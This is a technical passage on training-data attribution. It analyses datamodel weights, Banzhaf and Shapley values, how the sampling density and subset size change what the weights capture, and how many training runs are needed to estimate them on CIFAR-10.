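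Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, recount that Hammer and Holzman (1992) looked for the linear function closest to a given game in squared error and found that its coefficients are the Banzhaf indices. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) notes that the same approximation problem can also define the Banzhaf interaction index, which measures how players in a group affect one another's contributions.

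Marichal and Mathonet let each player i join a coalition independently with probability p_i, and they weight the error at each coalition by its probability. They credit Ding and co-authors with solving this approximation problem by projecting onto the standardised products, the same basis that Saunshi and colleagues use. The resulting "weighted Banzhaf" index of player i is f̂({i})/√(p_i(1 − p_i)), which is the formula for the datamodel weight when all the p_i are equal. Saunshi and colleagues cite none of this work. Their theorem adds the ridge and lasso solutions, and they apply the result to training.

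In the game-theoretic version, Marichal and Mathonet show that the best degree-k approximation of f is the only degree-k function with the same indices as f up to degree k. A linear datamodel is thus the only linear function with the same mean as f and the same average influence for every example.

They also show that the weight is a slope. If each example i has its own inclusion probability p_i, the expected output is a function of these N probabilities, and θ_i is its rate of change with respect to p_i at the point where all the probabilities equal p. In the toy example, raising the first cat's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and leaving the others unchanged increases the expected output by 0.0125.

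### When every subset has the same size

All of these results assume that each training example is included independently. But Ilyas and colleagues used subsets of a fixed size, as did Feldman and Zhang, whose subsets contained 70 per cent of the training set. Saunshi and colleagues call independent inclusion "precisely the setting" of linear datamodels, but they report training on sets of 5,000 images out of 10,000.

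Fixing the subset size changes the definition of average influence very little. We can draw an independent random subset by first drawing its size from a binomial distribution and then drawing a subset of that size uniformly. The datamodel weight is therefore an average, over sizes, of the fixed-size influence that Feldman and Zhang define. Those sizes barely vary on CIFAR-10 at p = 0.5, so the two definitions differ much only if an image's effect changes sharply between about 24,800 and 25,200 training images, which would be surprising.

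If the subset size is fixed, an image can enter only by replacing another. The difference between the "in" and "out" averages then measures the effect of replacing a random other image with image i, whereas the definition concerns the effect of adding image i to an otherwise unchanged set.

When every subset has k examples, the N differences between the "in" and "out" averages sum to zero. If we total f over the subsets that contain each example, then add the N totals, we count each subset k times, once for each member. The "in" averages therefore have a mean of E[f]. Each subset also omits N − k examples, so by the same argument the "out" averages have the same mean.

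Suppose that f really is linear, with true weights w_i and mean weight w̄. The difference for example i then works out as

E[f | i in] − E[f | i out] = N/(N − 1) × (w_i − w̄)

If every example adds 1 to the output, all subsets of size k give the same output and every difference is zero. However many models we train on subsets of that size, we can't distinguish this training set from one in which all the examples are useless. A positive difference means that an example helps more than the average example, so an example that helps a little can have a negative difference.

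When all the training subsets are the same size, the data cannot determine the constant added to every weight, so the penalty does. Ridge chooses the constant that minimizes the sum of the squared weights, which makes their mean zero. Lasso minimizes the sum of their absolute values, which makes zero a median of the weights. In lasso datamodels such as those of Ilyas and colleagues, which were fitted to fixed-size subsets, a weight of zero therefore means that an example is about as useful as the typical one, not that it is useless.

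How much this shift matters depends on the question. It is negligible for finding the few training images that matter most to a test image. Feldman and Zhang's networks had an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 when trained on 35,000 images and 76.1 per cent when trained on all 50,000. The extra 15,000 images added about 3.8 percentage points, so one more random image raises the chance of success on an average test image by roughly 0.0000025. The threshold for their list of pairs was 0.15, which is about 60,000 times larger.

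The sum of the weights matters for predictions at another subset size. Weights that sum to zero predict, on average, no change when 15,000 random images are removed, although the networks lost 3.8 points. Subsets of several sizes would provide the information needed to determine the sum.

Fixing the size also changes what counts as an interaction. Suppose example i helps less as the training set grows, so that its effect is a − b|x|, where |x| is the subset's size. With independent sampling, this is an interaction between i and every other example and adds to B_2, but with the size fixed, |x| is constant, so the effect is a plain weight. Ferrere and colleagues find no generally accepted version of the Fourier decomposition for distributions that rule out some corners of the hypercube, though they don't discuss fixed sizes specifically.

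For linear functions, at least, we can calculate how much of the variance depends on which of the two designs is used. Independent sampling lets the subset's size vary, and this accounts for a share of the variance of f equal to w̄² divided by the mean of the squared weights. If K of the N examples have the same nonzero weight and the others have zero weight, the share is K/N. The share is 0.2 per cent for a test image that depends equally on 100 of 50,000 training images, and 100 per cent for an output to which every example contributes equally.

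## How does the fraction of data sampled change what the weights capture?

A datamodel weight is an average over random subsets, so it can change when those subsets become larger or smaller. In the toy table, adding the first cat photograph raises the output by 2.0 if the near-duplicate is out and by 0.5 if it is in. At density p the near-duplicate is in with probability p, which gives

θ_1(p) = 2.0 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 2 − 1.5p

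This is 1.85 at a density of 10 per cent and 0.65 at 90 per cent. The dog photograph lowers the output by 0.5 in every context, so its weight is −0.5 at every density. Changing the density only changes how much each corner of the cube counts in the average, and the function f stays the same.

### Duplicates and joint requirements

Suppose that only k of the N training examples matter for a test photograph, and let the output be 1 if the model labels the photograph correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the k examples are duplicates and any one of them is enough, adding example i changes the output only when the other k − 1 are all out, so

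θ_i(p) = (1 − p)^(k−1)

If the model needs all k examples, adding example i changes the output only when the other k − 1 are all in, so

θ_i(p) = p^(k−1)

With k = 5, each of the five examples has these weights:

| Density p | Any one of the 5 is enough | The model needs all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6561 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.6561 |

A model's output might depend on only five training examples. If they are duplicates, any one of them is enough, and if they are jointly necessary, all five must be present. When 90% of the data is sampled (p = 0.9), duplicates get almost no weight, because another copy is nearly always present. At p = 0.1, jointly necessary examples get almost no weight, because at least one of the other four is nearly always missing. At p = 0.5, the weights are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell duplicates from jointly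 necessary examples.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If the model needs at least m of the k examples, example i makes the difference when exactly m − 1 of the others are in:

θ_i(p) = C(k−1, m−1) × p^(m−1) × (1 − p)^(k−m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This curve has a single peak, at p = (m − 1)/(k − 1). With k = 101 and m = 11, the peak is at p = 0.1, where each weight is about 0.13. At p = 0.5 each weight is about 10^−17, since eleven of the 101 examples are practically certain to be present. So a datamodel mostly detects the groups of examples whose threshold is close to the sampling density.

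The density also affects how linear the function appears. For two examples that the model needs together, f = x_1 x_2. Substituting x_i = p + sφ_i, with s = √(p(1 − p)), gives

f = p² + ps φ_1 + ps φ_2 + s² φ_1 φ_2

so B_1 = 2p²s², B_2 = s⁴, and the interaction's share of the variance is B_2/(B_1 + B_2) = (1 − p)/(1 + p). For two duplicates, swapping p and 1 − p gives a share of p/(2 − p).

| Density p | Interaction share, both needed | Interaction share, either is enough |
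|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 82% |

When p = 0.9, only 1 per cent of subsets lack both examples. A linear formula can match any three corners of the square exactly, so it can fit the other 99 per cent. A linear fit can therefore be good at one density and poor at another. The fit gets worse as k grows. If the model needs five examples, interactions make up 20 per cent of the variance at p = 0.9 and 84 per cent at p = 0.5.

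### From one density to another

If we know the Fourier coefficients at density p, we can calculate the weights at any other density q. By Proposition 2.1 of Saunshi and colleagues, the effect of example i on a particular subset x is (1/s) times the sum of f̂(S) φ_{S without i}(x) over all sets S that contain i, with the coefficients and the φ functions both taken at density p. This holds for every subset, so we can average it over subsets drawn at density q. Each φ_j then has mean (q − p)/s instead of zero, and by independence a product of |S| − 1 of them has mean ((q − p)/s)^(|S|−1). The weight at density q is therefore

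θ_i(q) = (1/s) × Σ f̂(S) × ((q − p)/s)^(|S|−1), over all sets S that contain i

At q = p, every term vanishes except the one for S = {i}, which gives the usual weight. For two jointly necessary examples, the coefficients at p = 0.5 are all 0.25, and the formula gives θ_1(q) = 2 × [0.25 + 0.25 × (q − 0.5)/0.5] = q, as it should.

An example's weight changes with the fraction of data sampled only through the example's interactions with others, because only sets of two or more examples contribute to the change. So if the weight differs by more than estimation error between datamodels fitted at two different fractions, the example must take part in an interaction.

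A weight that changes with the density p reveals interactions, but a constant weight doesn't rule them out, because interactions can cancel. The rate at which θ_i changes with p is the sum of i's pairwise coefficients divided by p(1 − p), so an example that reinforces one neighbour and duplicates another to the same degree can have a constant weight. Comparing only two densities can also miss interactions. The majority function on three inputs, with outputs of +1 and −1, gives each example a weight of 4p(1 − p). This equals 0.96 at both p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, so comparing those densities would miss an interaction that accounts for a quarter of the variance at p = 0.5.

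Lasso creates a different difficulty, because its threshold varies with the density and can set a weight to zero at one density but not at another. The common shift introduced by fixed-size subsets can also vary with subset size. A fair comparison would use independent sampling and unpenalised estimates, or at least correct for both effects.

### The weights and the learning curve

Let F(p) be the expected output at density p. Plotted against p, it is a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes with the amount of training data. As Marichal and Mathonet showed, θ_i is the rate at which expected output changes when only example i's inclusion probability rises. Raising p raises all N probabilities at once, and by the chain rule the effects add up:

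dF/dp = θ_1(p) + θ_2(p) + … + θ_N(p)

Probabilists call this the Russo–Margulis formula. For the toy table, F(p) = −1 + 3.5p − 1.5p², which has slope 2.0 at p = 0.5. The three weights at that density are 1.25, 1.25 and −0.5, which also sum to 2.0.

Average accuracy gives a rough idea of how much typical weights shrink on CIFAR-10 as the sampled fraction grows. It is a model output, so its slope against the sampled fraction is the sum of the weights that a datamodel for accuracy would have. Based on the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues reported, each additional image adds an average of 0.0009 percentage points between 5,000 and 25,000 images. Beyond 25,000, it adds about 0.00014, less than a sixth as much.

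A flattening learning curve also reflects interactions between training examples. The second derivative of F is twice the sum of all the pairwise coefficients, divided by p(1 − p). If the curve bends downwards at p, this sum is negative, and pairs of training examples are on balance substitutes for each other. Since most learning curves flatten eventually, this should be normal once there is plenty of data. Some pairs may still reinforce each other strongly, because only the total has to be negative.

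The slope of F, estimated from subsets of slightly different sizes, also supplies the sum of the weights that fixed-size sampling leaves undetermined.

### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values

Several common measures of an example's value are points on the curve θ_i(p) or averages along it. As p approaches 1, all the other examples are present, so θ_i(1) is the leave-one-out effect. θ_i(1/2) is the Banzhaf index. As p approaches 0, θ_i(p) approaches the effect of training on example i alone, compared with training on no data.

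The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its players, is the average over all densities:

Shapley value of i = ∫ θ_i(p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, give a short proof. If we draw p uniformly between 0 and 1 and then include each of the other N − 1 examples with probability p, a particular set of t examples comes up with probability

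∫ p^t (1 − p)^(N−1−t) dp = 1 / [ N × C(N−1, t) ]

This gives each of the N possible set sizes, from 0 to N − 1, the same total probability and makes sets of the same size equally likely. Shapley's original definition averages the effect of adding i with these same probabilities. *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) traces the integral formula to Guillermo Owen's 1972 work on the multilinear extension of a game. Applied to training, the multilinear extension is the expected output as a function of the N examples' separate inclusion probabilities.

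| Measure | First cat in the toy table | One of 5 duplicates | One of 5 that the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on an empty set (p → 0) | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf (p = 1/2) | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Leave-one-out (p → 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley (average over p) | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrating the Russo–Margulis formula from 0 to 1 shows that the Shapley values add up to f(full set) − f(empty set), which makes them attractive for dividing a payment among the people who supplied the data. Weights at a single density generally don't add up to this difference. For example, the Banzhaf values of the five duplicates add up to 0.3125, although the group raises the output from 0 to 1.

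The Shapley value also doesn't show how many of a group of examples the model needs. When the model needs at least m of k examples, the curve θ_i(p) peaks at a different density for each m, but the area under it, which is example i's Shapley value, is always 1/k.

In game theory, semivalues are measures that satisfy Shapley's axioms, except possibly the requirement about the total. Li and Yu add a consistency axiom, under which adding useless data doesn't change the values of the existing examples. Under these axioms, every semivalue is an average of θ_i(p) over some probability distribution of p. Beta Shapley values use a beta distribution, which lets a researcher emphasize small or large training sets. Knowing θ_i(p) for every p is enough to compute all the semivalues, but a single semivalue can't determine the whole curve because it is only an average.

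### Experiments at several densities on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks on random 10 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10 and 300,000 on random 50 per cent subsets. For some test images, the training images with the largest weights were quite different in the two resulting datamodels. In one case, a set of near-duplicates of the test image had the largest weights in the 10 per cent datamodel but not in the 50 per cent one. In other cases, closely similar images had large weights only in the 50 per cent datamodel. Apart from the effects of lasso and estimation noise, such differences can only come from interactions between training images.

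They explained the pattern with a thought experiment about a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. At high density, nearly every subset contains enough similar photographs for the network to label it correctly, so no single similar photograph gets much weight. At lower density, some subsets lack much of the group, and the regression can assign each member a share of the group's effect. This is the threshold case above, with a large k and a much smaller m.

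Their opposite example is an unusual photograph that the network labels correctly because of just a few training images. They expected a low density to work badly here, because each subset omits so many images that the regression may spread the effect too widely. With unlimited runs this explanation would be incomplete, because a single example that determines the output regardless of the others has the same weight at every density. Any disadvantage of low density must come from noise in the estimates or from interactions between examples. For example, a network trained on 5,000 images may not have learned enough to benefit from the one photograph that would let a network trained on 25,000 label the image correctly.

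They illustrated the same idea with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test point the label of the closest training example. The tenth-closest example can affect the label only if the nine closer ones are all left out of the training subset. This happens with probability (1 − p)^9, or 39 per cent at p = 0.1 and 0.2 per cent at p = 0.5. Lowering p therefore gives weight to a wider neighbourhood but blurs the differences between the examples in it.

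Ilyas and colleagues also simulated an ordinary linear regression on 125 examples with 150 yes-or-no features, each of which applied to between 10 and 50 per cent of the examples. The examples sharing a feature formed a subpopulation. Datamodels estimated at low p made better predictions for large subpopulations, while those estimated at high p tended to do better for small ones. The researchers concluded that larger p suits outputs that depend on small groups of examples.

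But group size alone can't be the whole explanation. The near-duplicates that appeared only at 10 per cent density were presumably a small group. Five duplicates and five jointly necessary examples are groups of the same size, yet their weights change in opposite directions, because the change depends on how many of the group's members the model needs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked a precise theory of how density matters. The change-of-density formula is exact for any f, but it does not predict which interactions a real dataset will have.

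*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* did not find one best sampling fraction. It presented results for predicting the effects of removing chosen groups of images at 50 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 75 per cent for the satellite photographs, and it used 20 per cent for grouping similar test images. Datamodels at the other fractions also predicted removals well, but each was better for some kinds of removal than for others.

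### Which density withstands noise best?

One argument for sampling half the data is that the resulting values depend less on the randomness of training. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, estimated the values of CIFAR-10 images five times with different training seeds, using a network's accuracy on held-out data as the output. The average rank correlation between repeats, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings changed almost completely with the seed, which makes them useless for finding bad data.

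Wang and Jia's theoretical explanation uses the fact that every semivalue is a weighted sum of the outputs on all 2^N subsets. Suppose an adversary can alter these outputs by a limited total amount, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To reverse the ranking of two examples, the adversary would concentrate on the subsets with the largest weights. The Banzhaf value gives all subsets weights of equal absolute value, so no subset is a better target than another. They define the safety margin as the smallest alteration that can reverse a ranking, and prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. With 20 training examples, its safety margin is 512 times the leave-one-out effect's, compared with only 13 times for the Shapley value.

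The theorem assumes that one of the two examples is more useful than the other by at least a fixed amount at every subset size. It does not apply when one example is more useful in small training sets and the other in large ones, which is when the choice of density matters most. The theorem also assumes worst-case noise and an evaluation of all 2^N subsets, whereas in practice the noise comes from random seeds and researchers evaluate only some of the subsets. The rank correlations may partly reflect how efficiently researchers can estimate each kind of value. The Banzhaf value has an advantage here because every run helps to estimate it for every example, as the difference between the average over runs that include the example and the average over runs that leave it out.

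The same difference of averages gives θ_i(p) at any density p strictly between 0 and 1, as Li and Yu point out, contrary to Wang and Jia's claim that only the Banzhaf value among semivalues has an estimator of this kind. Li and Yu study the whole family, which they call weighted Banzhaf values. Each is the weighted Banzhaf index of Marichal and Mathonet with the same probability p for every example, so it equals the datamodel weight at density p.

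They also replace the adversary with a simple model of the noise. The covariance between the errors of two runs is a product with one factor for each training example: a if both runs leave the example out, b if both include it, and c if only one does. With c smaller than both a and b, the most robust semivalue is the weight at density

p = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

Robustness here means the smallest worst-case entropy, where entropy measures how widely the estimated values scatter. If a = b, the formula gives a best density of one half, which agrees with Wang and Jia. If a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, larger subsets produce less noise, and the best density rises to 0.75. Fitting the noise model to real training on two problems with ten training examples each gave densities of 0.526 and 0.534.

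The best density varied much more in larger experiments. Li and Yu trained mostly logistic regressions, with 1,000 or 2,000 training examples per dataset, and tried 21 densities from 0 to 1. Across 20 datasets, the density that gave the most consistent rankings ranged from 0 to 0.85. It was below one half for 16 datasets, exactly one half for one and above one half for three.

They also gave 20 per cent of the training examples wrong labels and tried to find them by their low values. A density of 0.05 worked best on 13 of the 20 datasets. They measured success by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are truly mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. On a dataset called 2dplanes, the F1 score was 0.61 at a density of 0.05 and 0.35 at 0.5. But a density of 0.80 gave the most consistent rankings on 2dplanes, so a ranking can evidently be consistent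 without being the best at identifying wrong labels. Low densities probably work well partly because a single bad label does more damage among 50 examples than among 500.

Li and Yu picked the best of 21 densities after seeing the results, which favours their family over any single member, including the Banzhaf value. They also trained each model for only one pass, with very few updates. The experiments are good evidence that no single density is always best, but we can't tell from them which density to use for a fully trained neural network.

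### Sampling many densities at once

A researcher may not know in advance which sampling density will be useful. Lin and colleagues give an example from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training images that make the network mislabel certain test images. They trained networks on random subsets containing 1 to 99 per cent of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and recorded the probability of the attacker's label for one test image. The probability was near zero on very small subsets and near one on large ones. Removing up to half the data at random made no difference, so the effects of individual training images were close to zero at densities above 50 per cent. The probability changed somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent, so sampling only at 75 per cent would have missed the change.

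They solve this by drawing a new density for each subset from a grid of values and estimating the average of θ_i(p) over the grid, which they call the average marginal effect. Ordinary least squares on the 0s and 1s would not estimate it correctly, for two reasons. First, the inclusion variables are no longer independent across the whole collection of runs, because the presence of one example makes it more likely that the density was high and that others are present too. Second, the regression weights each density in proportion to p(1 − p), the variance of the inclusion variable, so a density of 0.5 would count almost three times as much as a density of 0.1.

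Lin and colleagues fix both problems by recoding the variables. If a subset has density p, example i's variable is

1/(√c × p) if i is in, and −1/(√c × (1 − p)) if i is out

where c is now the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the grid. At every density this variable has mean zero, which removes the correlation between examples. Its mean product with the output is θ_i(p)/√c, so each density contributes equally to the average. The regression coefficient is therefore the average marginal effect divided by √c, and multiplying by √c recovers the effect itself.

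Drawing p uniformly from 0 to 1 would give the Shapley value, but 1/p and 1/(1 − p) grow without limit at the ends of that range, and c becomes infinite. Lin and colleagues cut off a small interval at each end, which makes the regression workable but introduces a bounded error. They used average marginal effects to look for 50 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, with about 12,500 networks and an additional procedure to limit false alarms. Of the images they flagged, 97 per cent were poisoned, and they found 54 per cent of the poisoned images.

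Averaging over densities can also hide an example's effect. If an example matters only in a narrow range of densities, including the other densities in the average dilutes its effect. If it helps in small training sets but hurts in large ones, its average effect may be zero. Recording the density of each run lets researchers estimate a separate weight for each part of the range in addition to the average, though with fewer runs for each.

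### Nearby densities

Researchers usually fit a datamodel at one density and hope that its weights are informative about others, but harmonic analysis doesn't guarantee this. Saunshi and colleagues point out that an arbitrary function could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. Suppose the output is 1 if a subset contains more than 27,500 of 50,000 examples and 0 otherwise. Practically every subset then gives 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0.6. All the weights are negligible at both densities, and no feasible number of runs at one density would reveal what happens at the other.

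They consider this unlikely for trained networks, since enlarging the training set by 20 per cent probably changes a network very little. They leave a mathematical account of this stability, combining theory with experiments, to future work. Doubling the CIFAR-10 training data from 25,000 to 50,000 images raises accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, which is consistent with their expectation.

The weights can still change substantially when the outputs change little. Suppose a model's output is 1 if five particular examples are all in the training subset and 0 otherwise. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 raises the expected output by less than 0.05, from 0.031 to 0.078, but more than doubles each of the five weights, from 0.0625 to 0.1296. Using a datamodel at a neighbouring density therefore requires assuming that the individual effects of the examples change little, which is a stronger assumption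 than the one Saunshi and colleagues describe, that the outputs change little.

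## How many training runs does it take to estimate the weights?

Researchers can train models on only a sample of the 2^N subsets, so every estimated weight has some error. The error is easiest to calculate for Feldman and Zhang's estimator, which is the average output of the models trained with example i minus the average output of those trained without it.

Suppose we train m models on independent random subsets at density p. About mp of them include example i, and about m(1 − p) leave it out. Let V be the variance of the output from one run to another, which includes seed noise as well as the effect of changing the subset. A single example usually accounts for very little of V, so the variance within each group is also about V. The average of n independent outputs has variance V/n, and variances add when we subtract one independent average from another:

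V/(mp) + V/(m(1 − p)) = V / (m p(1 − p))

The standard error of the weight is the square root of this, or sd/√(m p(1 − p)), where sd is the square root of V. If the output has a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are:

| Density p | 10,000 runs | 300,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.0037 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.0061 |

Estimating a weight takes more runs at densities near 0 or 1 because one of the two groups is small. Of 10,000 runs at p = 0.9, only about 1,000 leave example i out, and most of the error comes from their average. Matching the precision of 10,000 runs at p = 0.5 takes about 28,000 runs at p = 0.9 and 250,000 at p = 0.99. This comparison assumes the same V at every density. Outputs may vary less between large subsets, which would lower the error, but seed noise remains and the weights may also be smaller.

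### The training budget of *Datamodels*

Later papers quote different totals for the number of networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained, including one million and three million. Their own table gives these numbers:

| Density | CIFAR-10 | Satellite photographs | Standard error on CIFAR-10 if sd = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | none | 0.0027 |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 | 0.0029 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 0.0037 |
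| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 | 0.0030 |

The CIFAR-10 column adds up to 3.15 million networks and the satellite column to 825,000, for a total close to the "four million" that Ilyas and colleagues mention in a footnote. Each image splits the networks into those trained with it and those trained without it. At every density, the smaller group contains about 150,000 networks for a CIFAR-10 image and about 75,000 for a satellite photograph.

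A machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 of the half-density CIFAR-10 networks a day, so training 300,000 took the equivalent of seven and a half days on one machine. If each run had occupied the whole machine for an hour, training them all would have taken 34 years. *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, says that regression requires thousands of trained models or more, and that this takes a lot of compute, particularly for large models. *DataMIL* (2025) says the same of robot control, where every sampled subset requires training a new policy (the model that chooses the robot's actions).

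### Why N weights need about N runs

Whether a standard error of 0.0037 is small depends on the size of the weights. The squared Fourier coefficient of example i is p(1 − p)θ_i², which is the part of V that comes from example i alone. Dividing the squared weight by its squared standard error therefore gives

(θ_i / standard error)² = m × (example i's share of V)

The shares of all N examples add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/N, and the average of this squared ratio is at most m/N. On CIFAR-10, a typical weight is therefore no larger than its standard error with 50,000 runs, and at most about 2.4 times its standard error with 300,000.

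Errors in the weights also increase the mean squared error of the predictions, by the sum of p(1 − p) × (error in θ_i)², according to Parseval's identity. If we estimate the weights by differences of averages, this sum is about V × N/m. At m = N, the added error is about V, the same as the total error from always predicting the mean. We therefore need several times N runs to get useful weights, unless we can assume something more about them. Even if f were exactly linear and free of noise, we would need N + 1 runs to solve for the N weights and the constant.

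Ilyas and colleagues' comparison using 100,000 networks roughly agrees with this. Here N/m is one half, so differences of averages should add V/2 to the error. If we treat lasso's rank correlation of 0.320 as an ordinary correlation, lasso explained about 10 per cent of V. Since its mean squared error was 1.38, V is near 1.54 and the expected addition is near 0.77. The differences of averages had an error of 2.05, which is 0.67 higher than lasso's. This gap understates the addition because lasso has some estimation error too. Although the predictions from differences of averages correlated with the truth, their error was also higher than the 1.54 from always predicting an image's mean margin.

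Finding a few large effects takes far fewer runs. Feldman and Zhang, for example, used a threshold of 0.15 for a change in success rate. The standard deviation of a success-or-failure output is at most 0.5, so with 2,000 runs at 70 per cent density the standard error is at most 0.024, and an effect of 0.15 is at least six times as large.

### When only a few examples matter

Suppose that only K of the N examples affect the output. We don't know which ones, so we have to distinguish their estimated weights from the noise in the other N − K. The largest of N independent noise values is typically about √(2 ln N) standard errors, or 4.7 for N = 50,000. By the formula above, a real weight exceeds this level if m times its share of V is greater than 2 ln N. If the K examples have equal shares and account for all of V, each share is 1/K, and the condition becomes

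m > 2K ln N

For K = 100 and N = 50,000, this is about 2,200 runs, or about 22,000 if seed noise makes up nine tenths of V. Reliable detection takes somewhat more, because the estimate of a weight exactly at the threshold will fall below it half the time.

Lasso achieves this scaling because it sets small estimates to zero. Lin and colleagues use a theorem from high-dimensional statistics to bound lasso's error in estimating their average marginal effects. When K effects are nonzero, the length of the error vector after m runs is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(K log N / m), so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as K log N. Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 50 million examples would raise log N by only 64 per cent, although K might grow as well.

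Ilyas and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, datamodels fitted with a lasso penalty to 10,000 networks predicted new runs more accurately than datamodels fitted without a penalty to 300,000. The lasso datamodels did this with fewer training runs than weights.

The K log N figure assumes that the remaining effects are zero or negligible even in total. Suppose there is no seed noise, the output has a standard deviation of 1 at p = 0.5, and 100 examples account for half the variance. The other 49,900 have equal positive weights and account for the rest. Each large weight is then 0.14 and each small one 0.0063. With 300,000 runs, a threshold of 4.7 standard errors is 0.017, so lasso with this threshold would keep the large weights and discard nearly all the small ones. Removing 1,000 of the examples with small weights would lower a linear output by 6.3, but the datamodel would predict almost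 no change.

Choosing the penalty by prediction error, as Ilyas and colleagues did, helps somewhat. If many small effects matter, the best penalty is lower, so the fit keeps more of them but also more useless examples. Ridge regression may suit outputs with many small effects better because it shrinks small weights without setting them to zero.

### Does regression beat a difference of averages?

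A difference of averages treats the effects of all the other examples as noise, whereas regression estimates these effects and subtracts them. If a linear formula can explain a share R of V, only (1 − R)V remains as noise. But fitting N weights uses up information from about N runs. For m larger than N, the error variance of a plain least-squares weight is approximately

(1 − R)V / ((m − N) p(1 − p))

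This is smaller than V/(m p(1 − p)) only if R is greater than N/m. With 100,000 CIFAR-10 networks, N/m was 0.5, but lasso explained only about a tenth of the variance between single runs. So plain regression would probably have done worse than differences of averages, and lasso's advantage must have come mainly from sparsity.

Regression is far more accurate than differences of averages when the output is nearly linear and has little noise. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods at p = 0.5 on eight datasets. Its subsets were sets of a trained model's input features, of which there were 8 to 241 depending on the dataset, so evaluating a subset required no retraining. Each method used 20 evaluations per feature, and the relative error was the squared length of the error vector divided by that of the vector of true Banzhaf values. For a nearly linear, noise-free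 function, the formula for differences of averages predicts a relative error of N/m = 0.05. The median errors were between 0.037 and 0.055 for differences of averages and at most 0.0012 for regression.

Part of the gain came from evaluating each random subset together with its complement. At p = 0.5, switching from a subset to its complement flips the sign of the single-player terms but leaves φ_S unchanged if S contains an even number of players. Pairing therefore cancels all the even-degree interactions in the estimates of the single-player terms. It would also work for training runs at p = 0.5, though it can't cancel seed noise.

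Liu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed accuracy and probability of failure, on the order of N log N evaluations are enough to bring the regression's squared error close to that of the best linear formula. A known lower bound implies that only the logarithmic factor could be improved. When they added random noise to the evaluations, regression gradually lost its advantage, and the two methods performed about equally at high noise levels. A margin from a single training run is a noisy evaluation, so results from feature attribution may not carry over to datamodels.

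Differences of averages are also easier to compute, since they require only a few sums. Each half-density CIFAR-10 regression had a 60-gigabyte input matrix, and there were up to 60,000 regressions to fit, one for each test or training image. Standard lasso programs ran out of memory or didn't finish in a reasonable time, so Ilyas and colleagues wrote their own.

### More subsets or more seeds?

A researcher who can afford M runs could train one model on each of M subsets, or r models with different seeds on each of M/r subsets. Split V into V_subset, the variance of f across subsets, and V_seed, the variance between seeds on the same subset. Averaging r seeds leaves a variance of V_subset + V_seed/r, but there are only M/r such averages. The error variance of a weight is therefore

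(V_subset + V_seed/r) / ((M/r) p(1 − p)) = (r V_subset + V_seed) / (M p(1 − p))

The error variance is smallest at r = 1, so training on a new subset always reduces the error more than repeating an old one with another seed. If subsets and seeds contribute equally to V, using ten seeds per subset makes the error variance 5.5 times as large. Even if seeds account for 90 per cent of V, it is 1.9 times as large. The 10 to 50 repeats that Saunshi and colleagues suggest are useful for estimating f at a particular subset, but they waste runs when estimating weights.

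This calculation assumes independent seeds. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* used independent seeds for CIFAR-10 but reused each seed across all the subsets in an experiment with GPT-2. A seed can shift the output by the same amount on every subset, and it can also have effects that differ between subsets. With reused seeds, subtracting each seed's average output reduces the noise by removing the common shift. The other effects remain, so weights estimated from one seed describe that seed's function rather than f, and averaging over several seeds is still necessary.

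Errors can also be correlated between test images, because the outputs for all the images come from the same networks. In an example from Ilyas and colleagues, a network with an unusually high margin on one dog photograph is likely to have one on another. Averaging the weights of many similar test images therefore removes less noise than it would if the errors were independent.

### Attribution for the whole distribution of outputs

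In all these calculations, seed noise only makes f harder to measure. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should try to predict this noise. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the output distributions over seeds when the model is trained with and without that example. They measure this difference by the change in mean (the leave-one-out effect on f), the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outputs in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other.

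The most influential example can differ between these measures. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction the most. Removing another shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. This second point had the largest Wasserstein influence, but it would have a modest weight in a datamodel of f.

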